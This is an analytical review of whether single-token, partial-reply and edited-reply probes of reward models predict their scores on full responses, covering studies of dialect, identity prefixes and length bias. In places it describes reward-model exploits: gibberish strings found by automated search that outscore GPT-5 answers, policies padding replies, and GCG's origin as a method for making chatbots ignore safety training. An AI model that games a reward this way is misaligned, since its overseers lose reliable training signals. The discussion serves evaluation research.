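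Measurements suggest that reward models trained only on complete replies can give useful but unevenly reliable scores to unfinished ones. In a summarisation experiment, Rashid and colleagues (2024) used such a model's scores for unfinished summaries to steer generation. This raised the average reward, as measured by a different reward model, from −0.11 to 1.57, which arbitrary scores would not have done. Training the steering model on unfinished summaries as well raised the average to 2.36.

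Several other groups compared the score of a partial reply with the same reward model's score for the complete one. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between scores for the first 100 tokens and scores for whole replies. That figure is probably too high, because it pools replies to many prompts, so differences in score level between prompts can raise it, and because replies shorter than 100 tokens count as both partial and complete. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) avoids the first problem by comparing replies to the same prompt, and still finds a positive correlation. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which divides replies into four blocks, the correlation is weakest after the first block and rises steadily after that. Some of that rise is to be expected, since the later partial replies contain most of the text of the complete one.

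*TreeBoN* (2024) describes the scores of partial replies as "chaotic and not accurate". In its examples, one sentence raises the score by 3.70 points and another lowers it by 2.66. A reply with a low partial score could still score very high once complete.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Nikulkov's. A partial score can correlate with the same model's final score and still be a poor guide to which reply people preferred. The studies also use different reward models, and they may differ in whether a closing marker follows the partial text. The weaker correlation after the first block is probably the most relevant result for single-token probes, because that block is the closest to a single word. Even so, a first block gives the reward model far more information than one token does.

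### When single words add up, and when they do not

Sensible scores for single words are still not enough to predict the score of a reply. That also depends on how the words combine.

Scores on isolated words can predict differences between longer replies when each word adds a fixed amount to the score. Suppose a user asks for three adjectives that describe a good teacher, and a reward model's score is −6 plus a fixed amount for each word: 2 for "patient", 1.5 for "clear", 1 for "fair" and −1 for "loud". As one-word replies, "fair" scores −5 and "loud" scores −7. The list "patient, clear, fair" scores −1.5, and "patient, clear, loud" scores −3.5. The gap is two points in both comparisons, so the one-word scores correctly predict which list scores higher and by how much, but not the lists' actual scores.

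This reward model would give its highest score to "patient, patient, patient", even though that text gets 0. In any reward model that penalises repetition, a word's value must depend on the words around it, so the score of a text is no longer exactly the sum of the scores of its individual words.

Negation is a harder case. A user asks whether it is safe to look at the sun through sunglasses. "Safe" is a dangerous answer, so suppose that it contributes −3, while "it", "is" and "not" contribute nothing. Leaving out the constant, the words in "It is safe" add up to −3, and so do the words in "It is not safe". A competent reward model would put the second reply far ahead. To represent this, the score needs a term for pairs of words:

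$$r(y) = b + \sum_i a(y_i) + \sum_{i<j} c(y_i, y_j).$$

If the pair "not" and "safe" contributes 6, the second reply rises to 3 and the first stays at −3. But a one-token response contains no pairs, so its score is $b + a(y_1)$, and no single-token probe can measure $c$. Two reward models could give identical scores to every token in the vocabulary even if this pair contributes 6 in one model and 0 in the other, and only the first model would score the safe and dangerous answers differently. A 300-token reply has 300 single terms and 44,850 pairs, and a real network can also respond to larger groups of words and to their order.

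Nikulkov gives an example of an error that depends on context. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the reply has 10 where 8 should be. In the model trained to give meaningful intermediate scores, the running score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as later numbers turn out right. The 10 is wrong only because it follows 3 and 5, so a ranking of isolated tokens can't capture this kind of error.

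Toy examples can't show how far real reward models depart from adding up a fixed contribution for each word. A word with the same connotation in nearly every context, such as a slur, might contribute roughly the same amount to the score wherever it appears. But a reply that quotes the slur to explain why it is offensive would be an exception, and a reward model used to train an assistant has to handle such replies too.

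### Agreement on tests, disagreement elsewhere

A reward model can also do well on ordinary replies but respond arbitrarily to a feature that never varies among them. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and pass the usual tests, but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

In the two-entry example, let the first entry reflect how helpful a response is and the second how fragmentary it is, and suppose that every complete reply has a 1 in the second entry. Preferred and rejected replies then never differ in that entry, so training leaves the head's weight on it at its random starting value. Suppose this weight is 0.5 in one reward model and −0.5 in another, and both have learned a weight of 1 on helpfulness.

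| Response | Hidden state | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | (3, 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Rejected reply | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The word "light" | (2, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| A code fragment | (1, 8) | 5 | −3 |

The two models rank the complete replies the same way, with the same gap of two points, and no test made of complete replies could tell them apart. On the probes, the first model scores the code fragment higher and the second scores the word higher. This difference comes from a weight that has no effect on any choice between complete replies, so it does not show that the models have different values.

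In the classic experiment on real reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same test accuracy but often chose different best-of-16 responses. Much of this disagreement came from differences between pretraining runs. The response that one reward model scored highest got higher scores from reward models that shared its pretraining run than from those that did not. The gap remained at the largest size, although that was only 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

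Those disagreements were about fluent text that a policy had written. Single tokens and random strings are further from the training data, so reward models probably disagree at least as much on them, though the experiment did not test this. That possibility is a reason not to treat two reward models' disagreement about a probe as evidence that they will disagree about ordinary replies.

Reward models can agree because they share the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models into an ensemble to cancel out their individual errors. This helped, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but it did not remove errors that all the members shared. Policies trained on the ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too wordy when the goal was general quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*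 (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is ideal for the members' average reward, including any bias they have in common. If ten reward models all give a low score to the name of an ethnic group, that is good evidence that the result is not an accident of one training run, but the models could still share a quirk that affects isolated names and has little effect on full replies.

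### Reward models made from probabilities

All of this concerns reward models with a linear head, which Razin and colleagues call explicit. There is another kind. Developers can train a language model directly on preference pairs and take the reward from its probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. This is an implicit reward model. It can start from the same base model and use the same data and loss as an explicit one, but Razin and colleagues find that it relies more heavily on the particular tokens in a reply.

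In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models were trained on prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. The four preferred replies expressed agreement, and the four rejected replies expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the replies, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, and it means the implicit models almost always ranked the paraphrased disagreement above the paraphrased agreement.

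The reversal occurs because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. When training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, other words must become less likely, and the largest drop may well be in a word that fits the same place, such as "Sure". An explicit model's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If "Yes, I agree" and "Sure, that's right" have similar hidden states, raising the score of one raises the score of the other.

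Razin and colleagues also prove that when all the training replies are single tokens and only the last layer changes, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training. An explicit one can rank unseen tokens correctly if the base model's hidden states are suitably arranged. This supports the idea that an explicit model can extrapolate to words that never appeared as replies in its training. But the proof assumes training on single tokens, while real reward models are trained on long replies, and it doesn't guarantee that accuracy on single tokens carries over to whole replies.

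With realistic data the picture is more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test replies | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
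| Maths | Same source as the training data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but those trained on chat did better when the subject changed to maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

Their experiments did not include token probes, so any conclusion about probes is inference. In an implicit reward model, the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The single-token score of "Freedom", excluding the closing marker's contribution, is therefore the first term in the score of any reply to the same prompt that begins with "Freedom". In an explicit model, the single-token score is not part of the longer reply's score. Nikulkov's comparison is consistent with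 this difference. Halfway through the replies, implicit reward models ranked 74% to 80% of pairs correctly, while standard explicit models were mostly near chance, although the implicit models were less accurate on complete replies.

In an implicit reward model, a token probe might then be more informative about a particular word, at least at the start of a reply, and less informative about the idea behind it. A high score for "Freedom" would be little reason to expect a high score for "Liberty", and competition between the words might even lower the score for "Liberty". In an explicit model, related words should get more similar scores, so their average is probably a better guide than any single score. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma language models using log-ratios of the same form as an implicit reward. A pattern in those log-ratios may differ in strength or cover different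 words in an explicit reward model built on the same language models.

### Random, searched-for and shortened gibberish

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used random strings to test how Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, handles nonsense. Random strings of 2,048 tokens averaged −3.42, while answers to the same prompts by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged +17.48. No random string outscored the GPT-5 answer to its prompt. This test alone would suggest that the reward model detects nonsense very well.

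An automated search then found two sets of gibberish strings that averaged +33.64 and +43.78. Score levels vary between prompts, so comparing responses to the same prompt is more informative. In these comparisons, 97.6% of the first set and all 800 strings in the second scored higher than the GPT-5 answer. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that with a gap of 26 points, people would almost certainly prefer the gibberish. A second Skywork model, based on Qwen, had the same weakness. It gave random strings an average score of −7.94, the GPT-5 answers +8.12, and the two sets of gibberish +16.86 and +14.81.

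The random test failed to reveal this because a random sample is unlikely to include the worst cases, which are rare. Zhang and colleagues scored eight random strings for each of 100 prompts. If none of 800 strings beats its reference answer, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of all such strings would. But with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 2,048-token strings has more than 10,000 digits, so even a tiny fraction of them is an enormous number. Scoring more random strings would have made the average more precise but would hardly have helped the researchers find the strings that score above +30.

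Scores on shortened gibberish were also a poor guide to scores on the full strings. Zhang and colleagues scored versions of the first set of strings cut off at multiples of 256 tokens. The shortest had negative average scores. Averages for longer versions varied but were modestly positive, and at 1,792 tokens the average was about +7, well below the scores of the GPT-5 answers. Adding the last 256 tokens, to reach the full 2,048, raised the average by more than 23 points, to above +30.

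The researchers cut text only from the end, so the experiment can't show whether the last 256 tokens score highly by themselves or only in combination with everything before them. The second possibility would be an extreme case of interaction. Scoring those tokens alone, and again after a different beginning, would separate the two explanations. In either case, a researcher who had tested only the opening pieces would have seen nothing alarming.

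This reward model led a benchmark made of ordinary replies, so its high scores on these strings are not evidence that it ranks ordinary replies badly. The scores matter most when training optimises strongly for reward, which is how over-optimisation arises. A developer who picks the best of 16 samples from a normal assistant will almost certainly never encounter such a string. The risk is greater in reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

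## Do single-token findings hold for whole responses?

Single-token scores and whole-response scores can in theory differ, and measuring how often they do requires experiments that score longer text. The researchers who introduced exhaustive token search reported the results most favourable to the single-token findings.

### Searching for longer strings

Christian and colleagues searched for longer strings with very high or very low rewards using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers had designed to find text that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. The search starts from a string such as "x x x" and repeatedly uses the reward model's gradients to propose token swaps that should raise or lower the score. The number of tokens stays the same throughout.

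The first searches tested strings of two or three tokens on GRM-Gemma2-2B, the reward model that had ranked "love" highest. For the question about the greatest thing ever, they found "LIFE" and "LOVE" in bold markup, which scored 9.45 and 9.05. For the worst thing ever, they found "regret" and "despair", also in bold, which scored 4.56 and 3.40. The lowest-scoring strings were mostly code fragments, but they included words for Jewish people for both questions.

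When searching for longer strings, the researchers dropped "in one word" from the question, leaving "What is the best thing ever?" One high-scoring answer (9.68) contained "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!" Another search started from a few sentences calling the question subjective. The resulting string still contained the word "subjective" and scored 9.34.

Several single-token patterns reappeared in responses longer than one token. "Love" scored high, and code scored low whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Noncommittal answers scored high on both questions, as "depends" had as a single token.

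The evidence beyond that is thin. Christian and colleagues name only one reward model for these searches, GRM-Gemma2-2B, and print just 20 results. The searches also return only extremes, so they can't show how scores vary with sentiment across ordinary strings. Christian and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept and say they did not formally test the framing effects or the agreement with human preferences on longer text.

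The longer strings are also no more natural than single tokens, and most are ungrammatical. The algorithm searches for the kind of input on which a reward model's scores are least trustworthy, as the high-scoring gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed. Agreement between the single-token and string results therefore doesn't show that either holds for natural responses, because both come from artificial probes.

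A ranking of isolated words doesn't show how much formatting can affect scores. As a single token, "LOVE" scored at most 4.56, so the bold marks added about 4.5 points, almost half the difference between this model's average token score and its highest.

### Base-model differences in trained policies

Christian and colleagues (2026) argued that a reward model's base model affects the policies trained with that reward model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, looked for base-model differences in the policies themselves.

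The researchers used short stories in which someone asks, for example, how their cake tasted. Each story gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated three weights using a statistical model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech in people. The weights are for being informative, making the listener feel good, and giving the listener a particular impression of the speaker's priorities.

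The researchers trained policies using all eight combinations of two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two preference datasets and two training methods. The methods were reinforcement learning with a reward model and direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For every pairing of dataset and method, the Qwen-based policy put more weight on information and less on the impression it gave than the Llama-based policy did. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset also affected them but did not remove the difference between the two base models.

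This fits the general idea that a base model's leanings persist through preference training, and Murthy and colleagues describe the reward model results as a similar finding. But it offers little support for the specific claim about reward models. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the differences between those policies came from their base models. If anything, the result suggests that a reward model has limited influence on a policy's leanings, because two policies trained with the same one remained different.

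The one exception was the balance between information and kindness that each policy seemed to project, which the researchers estimated on a scale where 1 is fully informative. Reinforcement learning brought all four policies to about 0.7. With direct preference optimisation, the Qwen-based policies ended near 1 and the Llama-based ones stayed lower. The shared reward model may have caused the convergence, but the training method differed too.

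The directions don't match the token results well either. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B had favoured communion words, such as "family" and "friends", more than the Llama-based ones did, but Qwen-based policies generally put slightly less weight on the listener's feelings. This doesn't confirm that a preference for communion words predicts social warmth, though it hardly refutes the idea, because valuing friendship is different from sparing a listener's feelings. The policies also answered with a single multiple-choice letter, so the study has no whole responses to compare with the tokens.

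### Dialect words and dialect questions

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) studied dialect, mainly the difference between standard American English and African American English, in both isolated tokens and full text, using the same ten reward models for each. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and two of them were among the ten in the original single-token study.

For the token scores, Yang started from three collections of parallel texts:

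- reasoning problems in both dialects
- tweets in African American English, with standard versions written by people
- question-answering texts that a rule-based program had converted into five dialects, including Appalachian, Indian and Singaporean English

Yang split these texts into tokens and kept those that appeared only in the dialect version or only in the standard version. The dialect tokens included "Wanna" and "lil", and the standard tokens included "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang then used each token as the whole response to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?"

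Tokens from the dialect side scored higher on average, at −4.19 against −4.74, an overall gap of 0.27 standard deviations. The gap was 0.17 for tokens from the reasoning problems, 0.24 for the rule-converted texts and 0.29 for the tweets. The effects are small, but nearly all the reward models showed them.

For the full-text scores, Yang used 1,200 reasoning problems. Each reward model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the problem in standard English and once after the problem in African American English. Which dialect led to a higher score depended on the type of problem. Across the ten models, answers scored 0.43 points higher after standard English on algorithm problems, but 0.14 points higher after African American English on planning problems and 0.08 points higher on logic problems. There was no clear gap on maths problems.

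The table gives each reward model's average gaps in that model's own points. A positive gap means that standard English scored higher than African American English.

| Reward model | Isolated tokens | Full problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3B | −0.45 | −0.03 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | −0.69 | +0.32 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −1.26 | −0.22 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −0.80 | +0.48 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | −1.04 | −0.03 |
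| QRM, Llama 8B | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B (pretrained) | −0.42 | +0.41 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Ai2, Llama 70B | −0.16 | +0.03 |

Yang concludes that preferences on isolated tokens and in full context can differ. In Yang's figures, eight of the ten reward models had a statistically significant gap on the full problems. The token gap matched the sign of that gap in four of the eight, which is no better than chance. The four include QRM's Llama model, whose token gap is slightly positive but rounds to zero.

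The size of a model's token gap doesn't predict the size of its full-problem gap either. To compare the ten models on a common scale, each gap was divided by the spread of the numbers behind it. The rankings by token gap and by full-problem gap then have a Kendall's tau of about −0.16, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few models. For example, both 8-billion-parameter Ai2 models scored dialect tokens higher, but on full problems the one built on a pretrained Llama favoured standard English and the one built on an instruction-tuned Llama favoured African American English.

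The token probe's apparent failure rests on a comparison with a serious flaw, because the two halves of the study measure different things. The token test scores tokens as responses, whereas the full-text test changes the dialect of the question and keeps the response the same. Preference training does not fix the overall level of scores for each prompt, so a gap of half a point between two versions of a question may reflect only a different constant for each version. That difference would not affect which response best-of-n selects for either version.

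Yang's single-token comparison is also confounded. Besides dialect, "calculate" and "lil" differ in topic, tone, frequency and how well they answer a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues found that both sentiment and word frequency were related to single-token scores, and Yang's comparison does not adjust for either.

Tokenisation could also put standard English words on the dialect list. If a tokenizer keeps "building" whole but splits "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe, "build" could be counted as dialect. Yang also took tokens from seven tokenizers, including some that none of the reward models use, so a reward model's own tokenizer may have split some of these "single tokens" into several. Because the same words recur across tokenizers and reward models, the more than 800,000 scores are far from independent, and the tiny p-values make the result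 look more certain than it is.

Even a perfect list of dialect words would miss much of African American English, which differs from standard English in grammar as well as vocabulary. For example, speakers often leave out "is", and scoring single tokens can't capture this because the omitted word has no token.

### Dialect in the reply

A better comparison would vary the dialect of the response. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 earlier reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used rule-based programs to convert the text into African American English.

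All 17 reward models scored the standard replies higher than the converted ones. The effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, much larger than Yang's token gap and in the opposite direction. The models also scored standard replies higher when the prompt was in African American English. When both prompts and replies were converted, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

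The conversion may explain part of this. The programs change grammar and then respell words to match pronunciation. In an earlier validation, students who spoke the dialect rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One converted reply in the paper has "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that penalised spelling mistakes would also score such replies lower, even if it had no particular response to African American English.

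Mire and colleagues therefore tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in African American English paired with standard English versions. Nine reward models scored the African American English versions higher, six scored the standard versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The texts were not replies to anything, so the researchers left the prompt empty, and they say the effect of this is unclear.

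Most of these pairs come from the same tweet collection that Yang used. In Yang's test, tokens found only in the dialect tweets scored higher on average, but whole tweets from that collection, along with a few hundred other texts, gave results in both directions. The comparison is rough because the two papers tested different reward models, but it avoids the problem of comparing a response with a prompt. Even without that problem, the token result does not predict a consistent direction.

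The true effect of dialect is still unsettled, because reward models penalised converted replies heavily but gave mixed results for tweets. Mire and colleagues call for a dataset of replies that speakers of African American English have written to real prompts, which would help settle the question. From the token scores alone, a researcher would expect reward models to favour the dialect slightly, but all 17 models penalised it on the replies most like those they normally score.

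### Names of groups and statements of identity

Some reward models gave very low single-token scores to identity terms such as "Asians" and "Jews", and Christian and colleagues warned that assistants might therefore learn to avoid mentioning these groups. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested identity terms in longer text by adding a short sentence to the start of a reply.

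The researchers trained reward models from seven base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data came from Reddit forums, where votes show which comments readers preferred, and from Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies. The researchers then made two copies of a reply and either put a different prefix on each, such as "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", or added a prefix to only one. The reward models took both copies as input together and picked the better one. A model that ignored the prefixes should choose each copy about half the time.

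A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum preferred a reply with "I am a woman." added to the start over the unchanged reply 98.8% of the time. It preferred the reply with "I am black." over the unchanged reply 99.4% of the time, and over the same reply with "I am white." 79.4% of the time. The prefix could outweigh the quality of the advice. The model normally picked the better of two different replies 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse reply began with "I am a woman."

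Whether a statement of identity helped or hurt a reply depended on the training data. Across the Reddit forums, it generally helped. In reward models trained on Anthropic's data, the unchanged reply usually beat the versions with either gender prefix, and "I am black." tended to do worst among the racial prefixes, although those results were noisier. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such a statement looks unnatural at the start of a machine-written reply. On a forum, it could be true and relevant.

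A low score for a group's name alone would not have predicted these results. The reward models differ from those in the single-token study, so the findings don't contradict each other. But the prefix tests show that the same identity term can raise or lower a full reply's score, depending on what the reward model learned from its training data.

Kumar and colleagues' results also complicate the base-model findings. Before reward training, they asked each base model which of two replies was better, and each model had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured the prefix "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on Reddit data, the reward models converged on similar preferences, favouring "woman" over the other gender prefixes and "black" over the other racial ones. Each forum supplied only around 10,000 comparisons, yet in the single-token experiments,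 a gap between base models could persist after training on 100,000 or more.

The difference may come from the training data. People on advice forums sometimes say who they are, so a reward model can learn from the comparisons how to score such statements. The same comparisons contain few, if any, choices between one-word replies. If this explanation is right, single tokens would exaggerate the influence of the base model, because they test the reward model on inputs that its training data cover least. This is only a conjecture, since the two studies measured different preferences, and Kumar and colleagues had to use a different method for the base models than for the reward models.

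Each of these inputs tests something narrower than the warning about identity groups covers. The score for a bare name shows how the reward model ranks that name as an answer to one question. A prefix shows the effect of a writer's stated identity, and a dialect pair shows the effect of language associated with a group that the text may never name.

The warning is about replies that discuss a group, such as a history of Jewish communities in Poland or an explanation of why a disease is more common among Hispanic adults, and none of these tests used such replies. There is now fairly strong evidence that some reward models respond to identity markers in full text, but the evidence that they penalise ordinary mentions of a group is much weaker and still rests largely on isolated words and short phrases.

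### Features that no single token can carry

Every response in an exhaustive single-token search is one token long, so the responses don't vary in length or contain paragraphs, lists or arguments. If features like these strongly affect scores for real replies, even a perfect measurement of each token would leave much of a reward model's behaviour unexplained.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) suggests what might be missing. Its method asks a language model to suggest surface patterns in a dataset and write each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false. It then checks which patterns are associated with a label and whether the association holds in a separate part of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to RewardBench 2, where the labels mark the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt. The examples below include the odds ratio, which is the odds of the stated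 label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the response | More often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses a request for personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Has at least eight line breaks | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Maths | Contains "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Has section headers | Preferred | 2.8 |
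| Ties | Has a bulleted list with under ten words | Preferred | 4.4 |
| Ties | Is much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the benchmark's Focus section, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. None of the 95 candidate patterns was significant in the section on following precise instructions.

Some of the patterns do involve words that a token search could score, such as "sorry". Apologetic language was strongly associated with preferred responses in the safety section. But an apologetic refusal is a good response to a request for someone's private details and a bad one to a request for a soup recipe. Scoring "sorry" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is doesn't show whether a reward model can tell these cases apart.

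These patterns describe the benchmark, not the behaviour of any reward model, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not run one on this data. A reward model might agree with the labels by counting headers or by checking facts, and we can't tell which from the associations. Their experiments on other tasks suggest that a classifier may not rely on a pattern even when it is strongly associated with the labels. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, paired a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second. Removing it had no clear effect on either of the two classifiers they tested, though the test used only 27 edited examples. For film reviews, removing 13 patterns strongly associated with the labels had no significant effect on the classifier's predictions.

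## Are edited replies and planted errors better guides?

Edited replies and replies with planted errors can test features that a single token cannot show, such as length, layout and factual accuracy. The identity prefixes and dialect conversions described above are examples of such edits.

An edit is informative only if it changes nothing but the attribute being tested. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and language models tend to change other things too. A model told to make a film review more negative may also fix the spelling. If the new version scores higher, the researcher can't tell whether the reward model favours negative reviews or correct spelling.

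### Cancelling the rewriter's other changes

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a correction for this problem. They want to estimate the average treatment effect, a statistician's term for the average change in an outcome when one factor changes and everything else stays the same. For a reward model, it is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big],$$

where $y(1)$ is a response with the attribute, $y(0)$ is the same response without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the researcher has to estimate the other score.

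The naive estimate of an attribute's effect is the average score of replies that have it minus the average score of replies that lack it. This estimate is biased when the attribute tends to occur with something else that affects the score. If the negative reviews in a dataset are also the sloppiest, the estimate for sentiment will include the effect of sloppiness.

The single-rewrite estimate compares each reply with a rewritten version that has the attribute switched. Reber and colleagues tested it on an attribute that should have no effect, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them. A Llama-based reward model called FsfairX gave one review these scores:

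| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but the difference is more likely due to the typos, which GPT-4o corrected without being told to. RATE switches the attribute back with a second rewrite and compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the estimate becomes −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

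The same thing happened across the whole dataset. As the researchers put typos in more of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length, and made long reviews in the dataset increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate changed a little, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

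Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is additive:

$$r = a(w, z) + b(\xi).$$

Here $w$ is the attribute, $z$ stands for features that the rewriter never touches, such as topic, and $\xi$ stands for features that it may change by accident, such as spelling. For a reply that has the attribute, the difference between the two rewrites is

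$$a(1,z) - a(0,z) + b(\xi_2) - b(\xi_1),$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the accidental features after the first and second rewrites. Under the first assumption, both come from the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel on average. The single-rewrite estimate has $b(\xi_{\text{original}}) - b(\xi_1)$ in their place, which is the −2.0 in the typo example.

Real rewrites can break the first assumption. In one of the paper's examples, a reply lists what a criminal justice degree can provide. When told to make the reply negative, GPT-4o changed it to a list of what the degree can't provide. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE would attribute this drop of about 0.07 to sentiment, but the negative version is also probably false. The second rewrite can't cancel the effect of that falsehood, because only the rewrite to negative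 introduces it.

Gradual drift would cause a different error. Suppose each rewrite polishes the text and adds 0.5 to the score. RATE then overestimates the effect by 0.5 for replies that started with the attribute and underestimates it by 0.5 for those that started without it. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but the estimate for each group is still wrong.

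The second assumption matters most for predicting scores on natural responses, because RATE compares two rewritten texts and never uses the original's score. Suppose a numbered list raises a tidy reply's score by one point and doesn't change a sloppy reply's score. If GPT-4o tidies everything it rewrites, RATE will report an effect of one point even for a dataset of sloppy replies, where the true effect is zero. The paper presents its two assumptions as sufficient conditions and does not claim that every rewriter and reward model meets them.

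### Length by itself and length in real replies

On well-known reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" often reported in reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared FsfairX with a model that the company NCSOFT designed to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including its length bias. RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

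A reward model with a small length effect may still choose long replies more often than short ones. Longer replies often contain more information in ordinary text, so if a reward model favours information, they will tend to win a best-of-n selection even if length by itself adds nothing to the score. The naive difference in average score between long and short replies may therefore predict which natural responses score highest better than the effect of length alone does, although it explains less well why they score highest.

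That forecast depends on longer replies continuing to contain more information. A policy in reinforcement learning can break this link, for example by learning to pad its replies, and the effect of length alone then becomes the more useful number. Reber and colleagues leave open how their estimates apply to the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward.

### Five features, and what people prefer

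In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrite to study five features common in machine-written text: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the same feature. The researchers paired the two rewrites, making 100 pairs for each feature, and collected three human judgements on each pair. The four reward models they tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

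Across all five features, the models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with it on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for structure, which people also liked. Reward models chose the longer reply 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

A high rate of disagreement with people doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model favours the feature. The reward models chose the reply with more jargon 47.5% of the time, so they had no overall preference for it. People chose it 20.9% of the time. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would still differ on about 49% of pairs, which is close to the observed rate for jargon.

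Human judgments are also a weak standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, roughly what random voting would produce. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged that feature themselves.

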